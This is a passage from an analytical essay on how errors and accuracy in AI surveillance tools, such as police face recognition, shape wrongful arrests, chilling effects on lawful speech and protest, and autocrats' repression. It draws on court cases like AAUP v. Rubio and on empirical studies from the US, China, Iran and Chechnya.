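The reliability of a human check on a face match also depends on who makes it. David White and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of possible matches from software that screens Australian passport applications. Students chose wrongly more than half the time when the faces were of adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, but specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. Specialist review is therefore useful, but an ordinary detective who looks at two photographs and agrees with the software adds little, because the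 software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the suspect. A bank record or a phone call to the matched person's employer is a better check because it doesn't depend on resemblance.

Accountability may help with both trust and indifference. In another of Skitka's experiments, participants who knew they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. Courts can also hold people accountable. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly relied on a face match alone to arrest him for cheque fraud. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused the detective immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). According to the complaint, the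 detective's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. The lawsuit could add a financial penalty for ignoring that policy.

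## Chilling effects on people who are never flagged

When police jail the wrong person, some people who hear about it skip a march, leave an article unwritten or avoid a website, even though no tool has flagged them. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful conduct because they fear being watched, flagged or punished. In the formula for total harm, this loss belongs to *C*, which the earlier example set at an invented figure of a hundredth of a day per person.

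### Why mistakes deter lawful conduct

Schauer's classic legal account, *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), traces the chilling effect to the risk of legal error. A court may punish lawful speech, and speakers can't be sure in advance where it will draw the line, so cautious speakers also avoid lawful speech near that line. Schauer accepted that a law may deter the speech it validly forbids, but saw harm when it also deterred lawful speech. He thought punishing lawful speech was worse than letting unlawful speech go unpunished, so he wanted rules that risk the second mistake to avoid the first. American lawyers usually apply the term to government action that indirectly deters speech, as Youn (2013) does, but the same reasoning applies to any lawful act.

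It can be written as an inequality. Let *p1* be the chance that a tool wrongly flags a person who does the act, and *p0* the chance that it wrongly flags the same person if they don't. Let *L* be what they lose if flagged, and *v* what the act is worth to them. They abstain if

(*p1* − *p0*)*L* > *v*.

All four are the person's own estimates, which may be badly wrong. *L* includes legal fees and weeks in a cell, even if a judge later clears the person.

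In a hypothetical city of a million people, no one has broken any law. Ten thousand of them want to join a march, and each would accept one day in detention in order to march. Anyone wrongly flagged is detained for 200 days. The police could use a tool whose mistakes are concentrated on marchers, or one whose mistakes fall at random.

| | Mistakes cluster on marchers | Mistakes fall at random |
|---|---|---|
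| Marchers wrongly flagged | 1% | 1% |
| Other residents wrongly flagged | 0.01% | 1% |
| Wrong flags if the march goes ahead | 199 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy | 99.98% | 99% |
| Expected cost of deciding to march | 1.98 days | 0 |
| Decision | stay at home | march |

The random tool makes 50 times as many mistakes but keeps nobody at home, because staying at home gives no protection. If its developer fixed nearly all the mistakes about people who don't march and none of those about people who do, its accuracy would rise from 99% to 99.98% and the march would not take place. If the developer also fixed the mistakes about marchers, the march would go ahead. We therefore can't tell from a tool's accuracy whether it chills dissent, because that depends on which people it makes mistakes about.

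The clustered tool also makes fewer wrong flags once people are afraid of it. If all 10,000 stay at home, wrong flags fall from 199 to 100, and an assessor who counted only those would report that the harm had halved, from 39,800 days to 20,000. But each of the 10,000 has also lost a march worth a day to them, which adds 10,000 days and brings the total to about 30,000.

In a real city, some people would value the march more than others, and those who would accept more than two days in detention would still go. Their risk of being flagged may grow as others stay home. If the police flag 100 marchers regardless of turnout, each marcher's risk is 1% in a crowd of 10,000 and 5% in a crowd of 2,000. Some of the 2,000 may then drop out too.

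Random mistakes create a different problem for whoever runs the system, because they weaken people's reason to obey. The economist Ivan Png described this effect in 1986 for mistakes by courts. A penalty gives people a reason to obey the law only if obeying makes the penalty less likely. Suppose the penalty is ten days in jail, and the police catch 60% of offenders and wrongly punish 10% of everyone else. Obeying the law then saves a person five days on average. If the police wrongly punish 40% of innocent people, obeying saves only two days, even though offenders are as likely to be caught as before. The same logic applies in Rozenas's model of repression, where members of a persecuted group gain little from loyalty.

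A ruler who wants to suppress dissent gains more from mistakes that fall on his critics than from mistakes that fall on everyone, but only if the public can tell the two apart. When police arrest a man who happened to have been at a march, his neighbours may conclude that he was arrested for marching, even if the tool picked him at random.

### Fear of standing out

People may not weigh the odds of being flagged at all. Penney (2022) argues in *Understanding Chilling Effects* that theories based on deterrence, by fear of either legal punishment or a loss of privacy, are too limited, and proposes one based on social conformity. In this theory, people who feel watched in an uncertain situation try to work out what others expect of them and then do it.

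If Schauer is right, the police could bring marchers back by proving that the tool hardly ever flags them by mistake. That proof may change little on Penney's account, because people would still take a camera pointed at a march as a sign that marching is suspect. Even the random tool might then keep people at home. Conformity would also affect what people say, since someone who wants to fit in may voice approved opinions instead of just keeping quiet.

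Both mechanisms could operate in the same person. A foreign student who could lose a visa has good reason to estimate the risk, while a citizen who just feels uncomfortable about a search may never think about a penalty.

### Measurements after the Snowden disclosures

Much of the quantitative evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively the agency monitored the internet. The disclosures are useful to researchers because public knowledge of the surveillance changed suddenly that month, while the surveillance itself did not.

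In a 2016 study, Penney counted monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. After the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, visits dropped by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop. Reading these articles is lawful, and hardly any of the readers can have had a realistic fear of arrest. The study's main weakness is that it compares visits before and after a single date. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, and some of the later decline may just be that interest fading.

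Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked people to rate the sensitivity of 282 search terms, then examined Google's data on searches for those terms in 11 countries. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by a few per cent. In the United States, searches for terms that were only embarrassing were largely unaffected, so a general loss of interest in searching is a less likely explanation. Google's data measure the relative popularity of searches and don't show how many people gave up a search.

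Sören Preibusch of Microsoft Research reported in 2015 that interest in privacy rose only briefly after the disclosures, and that people made few lasting changes to protect themselves. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, because a person can avoid a subject without installing new software, but it does suggest that people were less alarmed than the headlines implied.

Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment tested whether awareness of surveillance affects people's willingness to express opinions. About 250 participants saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and said whether they would comment on it, share it or like it. Some had first read a reminder that the government monitors online activity. The reminder made most of them less willing to express a view they thought other people did not share, except for those who considered the surveillance unjustified.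 A theory of conformity would predict silence about unpopular views in particular. However, the experiment measured only what people said they would do, and nobody in it risked a penalty.

Surveys tend to produce larger numbers than search data. In one that Penney published in 2017, about six in ten American internet users said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain things online if they knew the government was watching. But the writers' group PEN America asked 520 American writers in 2013 what they had actually done, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject. Critics object that self-reports overstate the effect, because it is easy to tell a pollster that you would stay silent, and people who dislike surveillance may use the question to protest against it. The gap between six in ten and the few per cent in the search data fits this objection, though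 the acts and the people differ too much for a proper comparison.

In a 2019 survey for London's Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events that police monitored with live facial recognition. The survey didn't check whether they did. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) cites early evidence that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance, but a count of protests doesn't show whether people stayed home out of fear or the police stopped them.

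Self-reports can also miss harm that no search index would record. Amy Stevens and colleagues (2023) interviewed people in Zimbabwe who had been targets of state surveillance, and related research covered Uganda. The Zimbabwean interviewees described online monitoring and human informants. They trusted one another less, which made it harder for activists to organise, and the fear spread to people around them. Because the researchers sought out people with experience of surveillance, such interviews show how a chilling effect works but not how common it is. Where speaking frankly is dangerous, the most frightened people may also refuse to be interviewed.

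None of these studies varied how accurate people believed the surveillance to be, so they don't test the prediction that mistakes chill dissent only when they are clustered. An experiment could test this fairly easily by telling some participants that a tool's mistakes fall mainly on protesters and others that they fall at random. If both groups became equally reluctant to protest, that would favour Penney's account over Schauer's.

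### How a private list led to arrests

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA) sued in March 2025 over the arrest and threatened deportation of foreign students and academics who supported the Palestinian cause. After a nine-day trial with 15 witnesses, a US federal judge found that the secretaries of state and homeland security, Marco Rubio and Kristi Noem, had set out to chill lawful speech (*American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, Young 2025).

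Most of the names came from a private website, Canary Mission, which says it documents people and groups that "promote hatred of the USA, Israel and Jews" on campuses. It listed more than 5,000 people. In March 2025, leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office of its investigations branch, to have his staff review them. Hatch had not heard of the site before that month. To speed up the review, his office moved analysts from units working on terrorism, counterintelligence and cybercrime. More names came from the website of another group, Betar, and from senior officials.

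The analysts had instructions to write reports only on people involved in protests, and they wrote them on fewer than 5% of the people they reviewed. That figure therefore does not measure the list's precision. Young made no finding on whether the website's claims were true.

From there the reports went to the department's national security division, which referred cases to the State Department. Officials approved almost every name the analysts forwarded. In at least one case, the website's own article was a significant source of support for its allegations. The process the ruling describes required a list and people willing to act on it, but it did not require AI.

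Officials could revoke a student's visa at their discretion. For green-card holders, Rubio used a 1990 provision that makes a foreigner deportable if the secretary of state has reasonable grounds to expect serious harm to foreign policy. In a related case, the government could identify only four earlier uses of the provision, all in the 1990s and none concerning speech inside the United States.

The papers on Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University, show how little evidence was needed. She had co-written an article urging the university to divest from companies with ties to Israel. The analysts attached Canary Mission's post about her to their report. A State Department official, Stuart Wilson, then noted that the investigators had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public support for a terrorist organisation. He recommended revoking her visa anyway,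 and his superior, John Armstrong, agreed the same day. On 25 March 2025 plainclothes agents arrested her on a street near Boston, and by the next day she was in a detention centre in Louisiana.

A review had therefore found the gap in the case against her, but this did not change the outcome. Armstrong testified that he had thought long and hard and had relied on her actions and associations, not her words. Young believed him, but ruled that Armstrong had misunderstood what the constitution protects as speech.

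### The scholars who fell silent

Young concluded that officials meant to make examples of a few foreigners who supported the Palestinians and frighten the rest, rather than deport them all and risk an outcry.

The inequality shows why a few deportation attempts can be enough to silence many people. The ruling names five people whom officials tried to deport. If, to use an invented number, 10,000 foreigners in the United States had been about as outspoken, each would have run a risk of one in 2,000. A scholar would still stay silent if deportation seemed at least 2,000 times as bad as not signing an open letter, and someone who stood to lose a job, a home and a country might well see it that way. The perceived risk may have been far higher. Rubio said in late March that his department might have revoked more than 300 visas, although he later said that most student visa cancellations had other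 causes, such as drunk driving.

Three professors with green cards testified about what they had given up:

- Nadje Al-Ali of Brown University stopped signing open letters and attending protests, declined a leadership position, dropped research that required travel, and abandoned an article about Hamas and Israel.
- Megan Hyska of Northwestern University had drafted an opinion piece criticising the Trump administration. She did not publish it.
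- Bernhard Nickel of Harvard stopped going to protests and signing public letters. He also cancelled a trip abroad to see his terminally ill brother, because he was afraid of travelling.

The ruling mentions no immigration proceedings against any of them. Al-Ali already appeared on a website similar to Canary Mission, so she had been flagged to some degree. MESA also reported fewer submissions to its annual meeting and said it had probably lost members.

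The government's witnesses denied that any policy of deporting people for their opinions existed, and its lawyers argued that the professors' fear was self-inflicted. The lawyers had some support from *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about army surveillance of civilians, in which the Supreme Court held that a merely subjective chill does not entitle anyone to sue. Young applied an objective test, which asks whether a reasonable speaker would censor themselves. He admitted that it was "somewhat speculative" whether these professors would have ended up on a list, but thought they could reasonably fear that any published article or protest might put them on one.

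Nobody had told the professors which acts were safe. The analysts had no definition of supporting terrorism, and Armstrong had never received guidance on what counted as antisemitism. Schauer's cautious speaker, unsure what is allowed, would react much as the professors did. The professors needed to know that officials would not treat lawful protest as support for terrorism. Because they had protested, greater accuracy about who had protested would not have reassured them.

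Correcting individual cases did not end the chill either. By the July 2025 trial, other judges had released two of the detained men, Mohsen Mahdawi and Badar Khan Suri, on bail and had barred the government from detaining a student, Yunseo Chung. The professors were still holding back, partly because they feared the arrest itself, which a judge's order weeks later could not undo.

This testimony is better evidence of a chilling effect than a survey. The professors described particular acts under oath, and government lawyers could cross-examine them. Hyska's unpublished article was an exhibit. A man is also unlikely to cancel a visit to a dying brother to make a political point. But the plaintiffs chose the witnesses, so the trial can't show how many of the country's foreign scholars reacted the same way. A fall in submissions to a conference can also have other causes.

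Young rejected one of the plaintiffs' claims, holding that the officials' public threats were not a separate violation under the case law on coercion because they were aimed at foreigners in general, not at the plaintiffs. *AAUP v. Rubio and Big Chill* (2025), a commentary on the blog Balkinization, describes the ruling as novel because it upholds the rights of the people who were frightened into silence rather than those the government tried to deport.

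### Rulings since then

On 22 January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge any adverse change in their immigration status, but an appeals court suspended that part, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the plaintiffs. Young's court released the government's files on the five students the same day it ruled, and the institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* describes the files as repeating unvetted allegations from Canary Mission and similar groups. The government has appealed and filed its latest brief on 29 October. By late November the appeals court had not set a date for argument.

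In August 2026, Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, went further in a similar case brought by Stanford's student newspaper and others. She ruled in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026) that the provisions the government used to cancel visas and begin deportations over speech are themselves unconstitutional. Wise wrote that freedom of speech "is not the government's to take" (quoted in Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). The government appealed that decision too, and the appeals court agreed to hear the case quickly, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal*.

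## When errors restrain misuse, and when accuracy makes it worse

When a government arrests innocent people, it frightens some of their neighbours into silence, but it also angers others and wastes its officers' time on the wrong suspects. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this anger and wasted time are enough to limit what dictators can do with AI. If they are right, errors restrain even a ruler who doesn't care about the people he harms.

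### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument starts with the threshold for treating someone as an opponent. A ruler who sets it low catches more opponents but also punishes many harmless people, who learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe. If he sets it high, he angers fewer people but leaves some opponents free to organise, and the resulting calm may persuade him that he has no opponents. They call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

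Anger gives the ruler a reason to care about precision because it raises *K*, the deployer's loss from acting on a wrong flag in the earlier decision rule. The tool in the earlier example scans a million people and flags about ten opposition organisers and 10,000 bystanders. If detention turns one bystander in 1,000 into an organiser, the police create about as many organisers as they catch.

Wrong flags also take time to investigate. Suppose the police can look into only 1,000 of the 10,010 names and can't tell which are the most promising. On average they will find one organiser, so a tool that flags 99% of organisers leads the police to only about 10% of them. This limit on police time protects people only if the ruler wants to sort the names before he acts. If the police skip the checks, every error leads to an arrest, and some rulers accept that. Xinjiang's officials sent most of the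 people flagged to camps, which took guards and buildings but little investigation.

Citizens also adapt by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or talking in person, so a model trained on last month's behaviour predicts this month's poorly. The people with the most to hide presumably adapt most. A tool may therefore start to miss organisers while still flagging the same bystanders. This helps the opposition but not the people flagged by mistake.

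The data may be false before it reaches the software. Local officials have a reason to suppress alerts when the central government demands stability, and to inflate them when it demands vigilance, as Stalin's regional police chiefs did in 1937. Companies that sell the software may also overstate its reliability. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), which describes research by Han Zhang, rulers have always needed local police and neighbourhood workers to act on surveillance data, but could barely check whether these people were patrolling and reporting. Digital tools that track the officials would ease that problem, but wouldn't stop an official from reporting what his superiors want to hear.

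Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, because that arithmetic depends on the false-positive rate. At the rate London's police reported for 2025, scanning a million people would produce about three wrong flags. Anastasopoulos and Lian would presumably answer that London's software only looks for faces already on file, a task they accept AI can do. The dilemma is more serious for a dictator who wants to find opponents he has never heard of.

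### The panopticon bluff

A ruler can also benefit when people believe his surveillance works better than it does. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They think the bluff is fragile. Frightened citizens hide their grievances, so the ruler doesn't know how many would turn on him, and the fear can disappear once people see the system fail.

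The research cited for this last step, on "algorithm aversion", found that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But the people in those experiments were choosing whether to use an algorithm's forecasts, and they weren't at risk of being jailed because of it. Someone who learns that a police tool makes mistakes has less reason to trust it, but may have more reason to fear it. A successful evasion, such as a mask that defeats a camera, seems more likely than a wrongful arrest to embolden people.

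The fear may also fade without any dramatic failure. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and revise their estimate of the risk.

### Covid controls in China and cameras in Iran

China's health codes are Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example. A red code could confine people to their homes, sometimes without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. Errors in phone location data sent some people into quarantine, and officials in Henan turned codes red to stop a protest. In October 2022, banners attacking the country's leadership appeared on a bridge in Beijing. The next month, people in several cities protested with blank sheets of paper, which censors found hard to object to. On 7 December, the government dropped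 many of its controls. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this kind of sudden swing from tight to loose control "threshold whiplash".

Errors probably played only a small part in this. Lockdowns confined people whether or not their health codes were correct. The November protests began after a fire in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue. A perfectly accurate health code would not have changed that. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention anger at the lockdown rules and mounting economic strain. The government had imposed a harsh policy on nearly everyone for almost three years, and it gave way when large numbers of people resisted at once. It then detained or pressured some of the protesters, so the backlash ended the lockdowns but not the pursuit of dissidents.

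In Iran the mistakes mattered even less. After the protests of 2022, the government installed cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women kept appearing in public without a headscarf. The base rate was high, so most flags could have been correct, which is the opposite of the rare-events problem. The government would have had the same trouble enforcing the code with flawless cameras, because there were too many offenders to punish.

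In January 2026 millions of Iranians protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. They rightly present this as evidence that surveillance could not control the public. But the regime could still resort to violence that didn't require it to identify anybody. Tokson suggests that surveillance which stops unrest early may reduce bloodshed while keeping autocrats in power. On that view, a more effective system might have prevented both the uprising and the massacre, though that doesn't make such a system desirable.

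### Does indiscriminate violence backfire?

Scholars of civil war debated backlash long before police had face recognition. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explained why violence that doesn't distinguish rebels from civilians tends to be counterproductive. Most people would rather stay out of a rebellion, because fighting is dangerous and they will share the benefits of a victory anyway. If soldiers may kill them whether or not they fight, staying out is no longer the safe choice, and the rebels can at least offer some protection. Others join for revenge. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) reports that Kalyvas's review of the evidence cites at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which such violence provoked more attacks.

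Lyall doubted that this evidence could settle the question. Researchers usually hear from people who joined a rebellion after an atrocity, not from those it scared off. They also rarely know what would have happened in the same village if the army had left it alone.

Lyall studied this question in Chechnya, where Russian artillery at two bases shelled settlements more or less at random between 2000 and 2005. One base's doctrine was to fire at irregular times so that insurgents would risk being hit whenever they moved around. The other base fired 29% of the strikes, mostly by accident or because soldiers were drunk. For each of 159 strikes, Lyall paired the settlement that was hit with a similar one that was not, and counted insurgent attacks in both during the 90 days before and the 90 days after the strike.

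| Average number of insurgent attacks | 90 days before | 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled settlements | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Similar settlements, not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks fell on average by 0.61 in the shelled settlements and by 0.10 in the others, so Lyall attributes a drop of 0.51, or about 24%, to the shelling. Across all the strikes, that is about 81 fewer attacks, with an uncertainty range of 28 to 136. The insurgents do not seem to have simply shifted their attacks to neighbouring settlements, where attacks fell at about the same rate whether or not the nearby village had been shelled. The shelling killed at least 265 residents.

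Villagers may have blamed the insurgents for putting them in danger. Insurgents who depend on villagers for food and shelter have to listen when the villagers ask for the attacks to stop. Lyall offers this as a plausible explanation but had no data on individual insurgents to test it.

Ninety days is a short period for measuring resentment, but first attacks after a strike were most likely within two weeks and became less likely after that, which is some evidence against a slow build-up of anger. A man who left to fight in a distant district would not appear in the figures for his own village or its neighbours. Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about who wins wars, and he could not compare shelling with a gentler approach because the Russian army didn't try one.

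The two positions are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on how much violence a government uses. Zhukov (2023) finds evidence, both in Chechnya and across countries, that repression increases resistance until the violence passes a threshold. Beyond that point, civilians conclude that helping the opposition is more dangerous for them than helping the government, and they generally do not rebel, even if they know the government does most of the harm. A ruler whose mistakes are causing a backlash could therefore respond by making fewer mistakes, which would spare bystanders, or by becoming far more violent, which would harm more of them.

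Artillery fired at random is about as inaccurate as repression can be. If it can suppress attacks for even three months, errors alone won't reliably provoke a backlash.

### When backlash restrains a ruler

People have most reason to resist when staying quiet no longer protects them, and a tool has to make many errors before that happens. If it wrongly flags 1% of residents, someone who stays quiet still has a 99% chance of being left alone, while open opposition may be much riskier. By contrast, people in a locked-down Chinese city in 2022 could not get out by behaving well.

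Angry people also have to find one another. The depositors in Henan used the same few banks, shared a grievance and already planned to meet. People on a secret watchlist are flagged one at a time, and most never learn who else is on it. Even a well-organised minority can lack allies if the majority believes that the police flag only people who deserve it.

Digital surveillance may cause less anger than surveillance by human agents. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) gave college students in two regions of China different information about how surveillance worked. Reading about digital surveillance damaged their trust in other people less than reading about human agents did. Xu argues that this is because no person intrudes on anyone's private life. The students only read about surveillance, so the experiment is better evidence about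 the general public than about victims of surveillance. The public's reaction still matters, because victims of a mistake need its support.

Even a large, organised opposition can lose to a government with enough soldiers willing to shoot. Backlash restrains rulers who have too few troops or can't be sure their troops will obey. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers into the National Assembly, where staff and politicians blocked their way, and the soldiers did not fire. Tokson fears that automated policing will weaken this check, because machines cannot feel ashamed and a ruler would need fewer people to cooperate.

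Courts and elections make backlash much less dangerous for the victims. Police in Fargo changed their rules after one wrongful arrest became public, and nobody had to risk their life to bring that about. An assessor who relies on backlash as a safeguard should therefore ask where a tool is likely to end up. A developer that sells it to a police force in a place with an independent press and judges may be right to expect that serious errors will have consequences for the force, but the same tool could go next to a government that has neither.

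### What better tools have done in China

The activist Nikolay Glukhin staged a one-man demonstration in 2019, and the surveillance system on Moscow's underground identified him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this had violated his right to privacy. The system identified him correctly, and a more accurate one would identify more people like him.

The best statistical evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for face-recognition AI. Police bought more face-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

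Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because police buy these systems where they expect trouble. The researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest and which police can't control. Weather that usually led to unrest led to less of it in areas where police had bought more face recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in past purchases weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in joint purchases of AI and cameras weakened it by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect.

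The estimate of a quarter is rather uncertain. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Although the weather was random, the purchases were not, so other measures that police took at the same time might explain part of the result. Past unrest and local leaders' career ambitions apparently do not. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They found that police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later and assigned a larger share of new recruits to desk jobs, which somewhat supports Tokson's worry about manpower.

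*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with different data. It combines 136,330 protests with a map of cameras made from 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more capacity for face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras without face recognition made no reliable difference to the total number of protests in a city. In the most heavily watched places, they seemed to reduce protests within 200 metres, and may have pushed some of those protests a few streets away.

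If AI surveillance worked mainly by making people afraid of being watched, visible cameras should have reduced protest across the city. The pattern fits better with police identifying organisers and stopping them before a protest grows. But neither study measured how often the software was right, so some of the effect could still come from fear of a tool that makes many mistakes.

In an earlier study, *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), Xu asked what rulers do when they learn more about their citizens. A ruler who can't distinguish committed opponents from the merely discontented has to keep the discontented happy with welfare and public services that everyone can use, which leaves the committed opponents with few followers. Once he can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than providing those benefits.

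Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that linked population databases with identity checks at hotels and stations, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in counties that didn't yet. Local governments with the system spent more on public security and less on welfare, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods.

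The measures are imperfect, because security budgets also pay for ordinary policing and the arrest data come from a list of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission, which cannot know of every case. After removing incomplete entries, Xu was left with 4,531 recorded detentions over 12 years, or about one and a half per county. But spending and arrests moved in the direction predicted by both the theory and the earlier model in which better information makes repression more attractive.

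Xu's result may be the best evidence for the argument from unreliability. Chinese officials who couldn't find the people they wanted to arrest apparently spent more on public services for everybody else. The result also means that *C*, the harm to people whom the tool never flags, should include the public services they lose when the police get better at finding dissidents.

### Bystanders and dissidents

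Higher accuracy can both spare bystanders and expose dissidents. To compare the two effects, suppose a dictatorship replaces a poor tool with a better one. As before, there are ten organisers among a million people. A flagged organiser spends 1,000 days in prison, and a flagged bystander spends two days in a cell.

| | Poor tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers caught | 50% | 99% |
| Other residents wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
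| Days of detention for organisers | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Days of detention for bystanders | 20,000 | 200 |
| Total days | 25,000 | 10,100 |

Measured in days, the better tool does 60% less harm, although the organisers spend almost twice as long in prison between them. But the table omits the effect on their movement, which might survive with five of its ten organisers free but probably won't with all of them in prison. The better tool reduces total detention by 14,900 days, or about 21 minutes for each of the million residents. If losing the movement is worse for the average resident than 21 minutes in a cell, the better tool does more harm overall. Most people would presumably accept more time in a cell than that for a chance to be rid of a dictator.

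The comparison also assumes that the ruler would have used the poor tool. If its errors would have deterred him, the better tool adds 10,100 days of detention.

For a tool that looks for people planning a bombing, the extra captures would be a benefit, and there would be little reason to object to the improvement. The error rates could be identical in the two cases, which differ in whether anyone should be looking for the people the tool targets.

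### Whether to ask first if a tool works

Critics of AI disagree about how much attention error rates deserve. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people should first ask whether a system works. They analysed 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and found problems ranging from bad data to tasks that no software could perform. Michigan's automated system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

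Some complain that even critics tend to believe the sales material. Someone who warns that a tool will be all-powerful in the wrong hands has accepted that it does what the seller says, and may help advertise it.

Their practical argument is about the law. Courts and regulators often struggle with questions of fairness, but they have long experience with products that don't work. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a consumer product without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone. A person challenging a government decision has a stronger case if the software behind it was little better than arbitrary. But some of these remedies would not help the people a tool harms. Warranty law mainly compensates the buyer, and a police force that is satisfied with its unreliable software has no reason to sue.

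Britain's English-language tests show their approach at its best. After the BBC exposed cheating in 2014, the testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for others. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office started cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts later put the error rate at 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the invalid results, about 340 to 10,200 tests were wrongly classified. Some 12,500 people appealed immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only some of them by disproving the allegation. Hardly anyone objects to catching exam cheats, so the dispute was about the errors and how the government handled them.

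Other critics worry that a focus on flaws invites developers to repair systems that nobody should have built. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum made this argument in a 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. One of their examples of bias was face recognition that performs worse on women and people with darker skin. Fixing that bias would make those people easier to track. The same reasoning applies to other errors in a system whose purpose is wrong.

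Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson object to what they call physiognomic AI, which Raji and colleagues summarise as AI that tries to infer or create hierarchies of personal characteristics from people's appearance. Software that ranks strangers by how criminal they look can create a hierarchy that employers and police act on, even if it measures nothing. Raji and colleagues also reject such software, but because they consider the task impossible. They admit that arguments from impossibility can rest on contested philosophical or moral claims and may need evidence of specific failures to be useful in practice.

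Raji and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that criticizing a system's errors invites developers to fix them. People disagree about which purposes are acceptable, and a government that wants to find dissidents will not ban the search for them. An error rate is easier to establish, and showing it can help someone who is in jail now. Many harmful systems also have a respectable official purpose, such as preventing fraud, so objecting to the purpose won't stop them. Raji and colleagues also don't claim that a working product is automatically acceptable. They think people should start weighing its benefits and drawbacks once it works.

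A counterargument is that sellers can fix errors. Developers can use an audit that finds a high error rate to decide what to work on, and a system that passes the next audit is harder to oppose. Anastasopoulos and Lian advise supporters of democracy to publicise the failures of surveillance systems so that people fear them less. This seems sensible, but the officials who run those systems can read the same reports.

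Critics of a tool can decide which argument to lead with by imagining that the tool works perfectly. Perfect voice recognition would have removed most of the complaint about the English tests. A perfect method of identifying gay men would be a catastrophe in a country that imprisons them, and a campaign against false positives there would miss the main harm. Police face recognition is somewhere in between. Campaigners who relied on the 92% figure from Cardiff have a much weaker case now that London police report ten false alerts in three million scans. Those who objected to scanning crowds at all can still make the argument they made in 2017.

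## How a risk assessment can count the harm of an unreliable capability

Imagining a perfect tool shows whether its purpose is harmful. Someone who has to rank an imperfect tool against other dangers also needs to know what its mistakes do, and can find out by asking five questions:

1. Does harm need a correct output?
2. Who pays for a wrong one?
3. Can the deployer choose the threshold, or try again?
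4. Would the output serve as a justification?
5. Do people change their behaviour because the tool exists?

The answers supply most of the values in the earlier formula for total harm and suggest whether the deployer would use the tool.

### Evidence for the answers

An assessor can test whether harm depends on a correct output by tracing what happens to a person named in a wrong one, who could stop it, and how long that would take. For tools already in use, dates of release from custody, complaint files and court records show this. For a new tool, the assessor can look at how the same agency treats mistakes by informants or older software. If a wrong output hurts only the misuser, low accuracy lowers the estimated harm proportionally. Otherwise, it lowers only the harm to the intended targets, and only if the tool's errors consist of missing them.

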